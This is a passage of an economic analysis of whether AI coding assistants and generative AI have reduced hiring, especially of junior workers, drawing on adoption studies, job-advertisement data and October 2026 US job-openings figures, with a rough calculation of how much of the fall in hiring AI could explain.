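One year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one. Average technical hiring at the reviewed firms fell from about 55 people a quarter to 51. The review led only a minority of them to adopt Copilot, so the effect on that minority must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at the firms that adopted because of the review fell to about 39 people a quarter, a drop of 29%. Separations did not change. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady.

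Their checks support a causal interpretation. Contract reviews didn't affect technical hiring before Copilot was launched, and afterwards they didn't affect hiring for jobs such as accounting. Vacancies also took no longer to fill, so firms seem to have wanted fewer workers, rather than having trouble finding them.

This is strong evidence that AI can reduce hiring without layoffs. But it covers only one kind of work at large firms, and programmers these firms did not hire may have found jobs elsewhere. The study also provides evidence for other causes. Between January 2022 and December 2024, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% at firms that never adopted Copilot. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to a wider contraction that affected both adopters and non-adopters.

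Studies without such an experiment find a similar shift away from junior staff. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* uses the résumés of 62 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts firms as adopters if they advertised for people to introduce generative AI, and finds that junior employment falls sharply after adoption. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that companies adopting AI had 6.7% more senior employees after five years and 3% fewer junior ones. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters were already hiring more than other firms before they adopted AI, so AI may explain little of the rise in senior jobs.

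International data also suggest that AI changes the kinds of workers firms want more than the number. Khosravi and Liu (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand*, analyse 77.8 million job advertisements from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025, following each firm separately in each country where it recruits (37,395 firm-country pairs). According to *Inside the AI Revolution*, a summary by LinkUp, which supplied the data, firms changed what they hired for more than how much they hired after ChatGPT appeared. The most exposed employers did not necessarily advertise fewer jobs.

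That finding is compatible with losses in particular occupations. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes research by Klein Teeselink and Carey on hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertisements fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations such as data entry, where AI could automate many of the tasks. Klein Teeselink and Carey also find that two equally exposed jobs can fare very differently, depending on which tasks AI takes over. A bookkeeper may become more valuable if AI takes over only the routine entries, but easier to replace if it takes over the difficult judgements.

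### How much of the fall in hiring could the gap explain?

Even a large gap among young workers in exposed jobs may have little effect on national hiring, because there are not many such workers. A rough calculation can show how large the effect could be if AI caused the whole 19% gap and the ADP figures applied to the entire country.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Employees on US payrolls (5.37 million hires ÷ 3.4%) | 158 million |
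| Aged 22–25 (10%) | 15.8 million |
| In the two most exposed quintiles (57%) | 9.0 million |
| Missing jobs (21 points, the difference between +10% and −11%) | 1.9 million |
| Missing jobs added each month, on average over 43 months | 44,000 |

Employers made 6.40 million hires a month in 2022 and 5.37 million in October 2026, a fall of 1.04 million. If each missing job means one fewer hire, the gap accounts for about 4% of that fall.

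This estimate is too low, because some of the missing workers would also have left their jobs, and employers would have hired replacements. About 3.3% of all US employees leave their employer each month. At that rate, 1.9 million more jobs would have required about 62,000 replacement hires a month by mid-2026. The gap was also growing by about 36,000 jobs a month. The total is about 98,000 missing hires a month, or just over 9% of the fall in hiring. Young people change jobs more often than average, and if 5% of them left each month, the share would be about an eighth.

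Several of the assumptions probably make these figures too high. The ADP sample has a larger share of exposed jobs than the country as a whole, and people aged 22 to 25 make up less than the 10% used here. Controlling for education would halve the gap. If the national gap is only a sixth as large as in the ADP data, as the American Community Survey suggests for 2022 to 2024, the result falls from about 9% to less than 2%. Some young people who could not get an exposed job will also have taken a less exposed one, which partly offsets the missing hires and makes the gap look bigger by raising employment in the comparison group.

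The calculation also leaves out any hiring that AI could have prevented among workers over 25 or in the three less exposed quintiles of jobs, and any caution about AI that affects all employers alike. It ignores vacancy chains too, in which a worwho changes jobs leaves a vacancy for someone else to fill. If these chains doubled the number of hires that each missing job prevented, the estimate would rise from just over 9% to about a fifth. The result is a generous estimate of what this gap can explain, but AI's total effect could be larger or smaller.

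In Raymond and Dillon's study, firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review made about 16 fewer technical hires a quarter. The average firm had 8,000 employees, so this was 0.2% of its workforce a quarter, or a little under 0.07% a month. If every US employer had cut hiring by the same share of its workforce, the hires rate would be less than 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with an actual fall of 0.8 points since 2022. Most employers have far fewer programmers than these firms, so the effect of coding assistants should be even smaller. But the study ends in mid-2025, and AI has become much better at programming since then.

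### Openings in finance and professional services in October 2026

In October 2026, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and, Irwin reports, by 108,000 in professional and business services. Both industries employ many office workers, so their openings should be weak if AI were steadily reducing demand for such workers. Total openings rose by 214,000, which means openings in all other industries combined fell by 56,000.

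Openings rose that month, but hires across the economy fell by 104,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics described both openings and hires as "little changed", according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

The industry figures are even noisier, and they are a poor guide to which workers employers want. Professional and business services include security guards, cleaners and temporary staff as well as lawyers and consultants. If a bank advertises for experienced risk managers but hires fewer trainees, openings in an exposed industry can rise while the gap that the Stanford economists found widens.

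October's figures weaken the argument that demand for workers is falling across these industries, but one month of data cannot show whether AI has reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Better evidence that demand is recovering would be several months of higher job openings followed by more hires, along with a narrower gap in the ADP data for workers aged 22 to 25.
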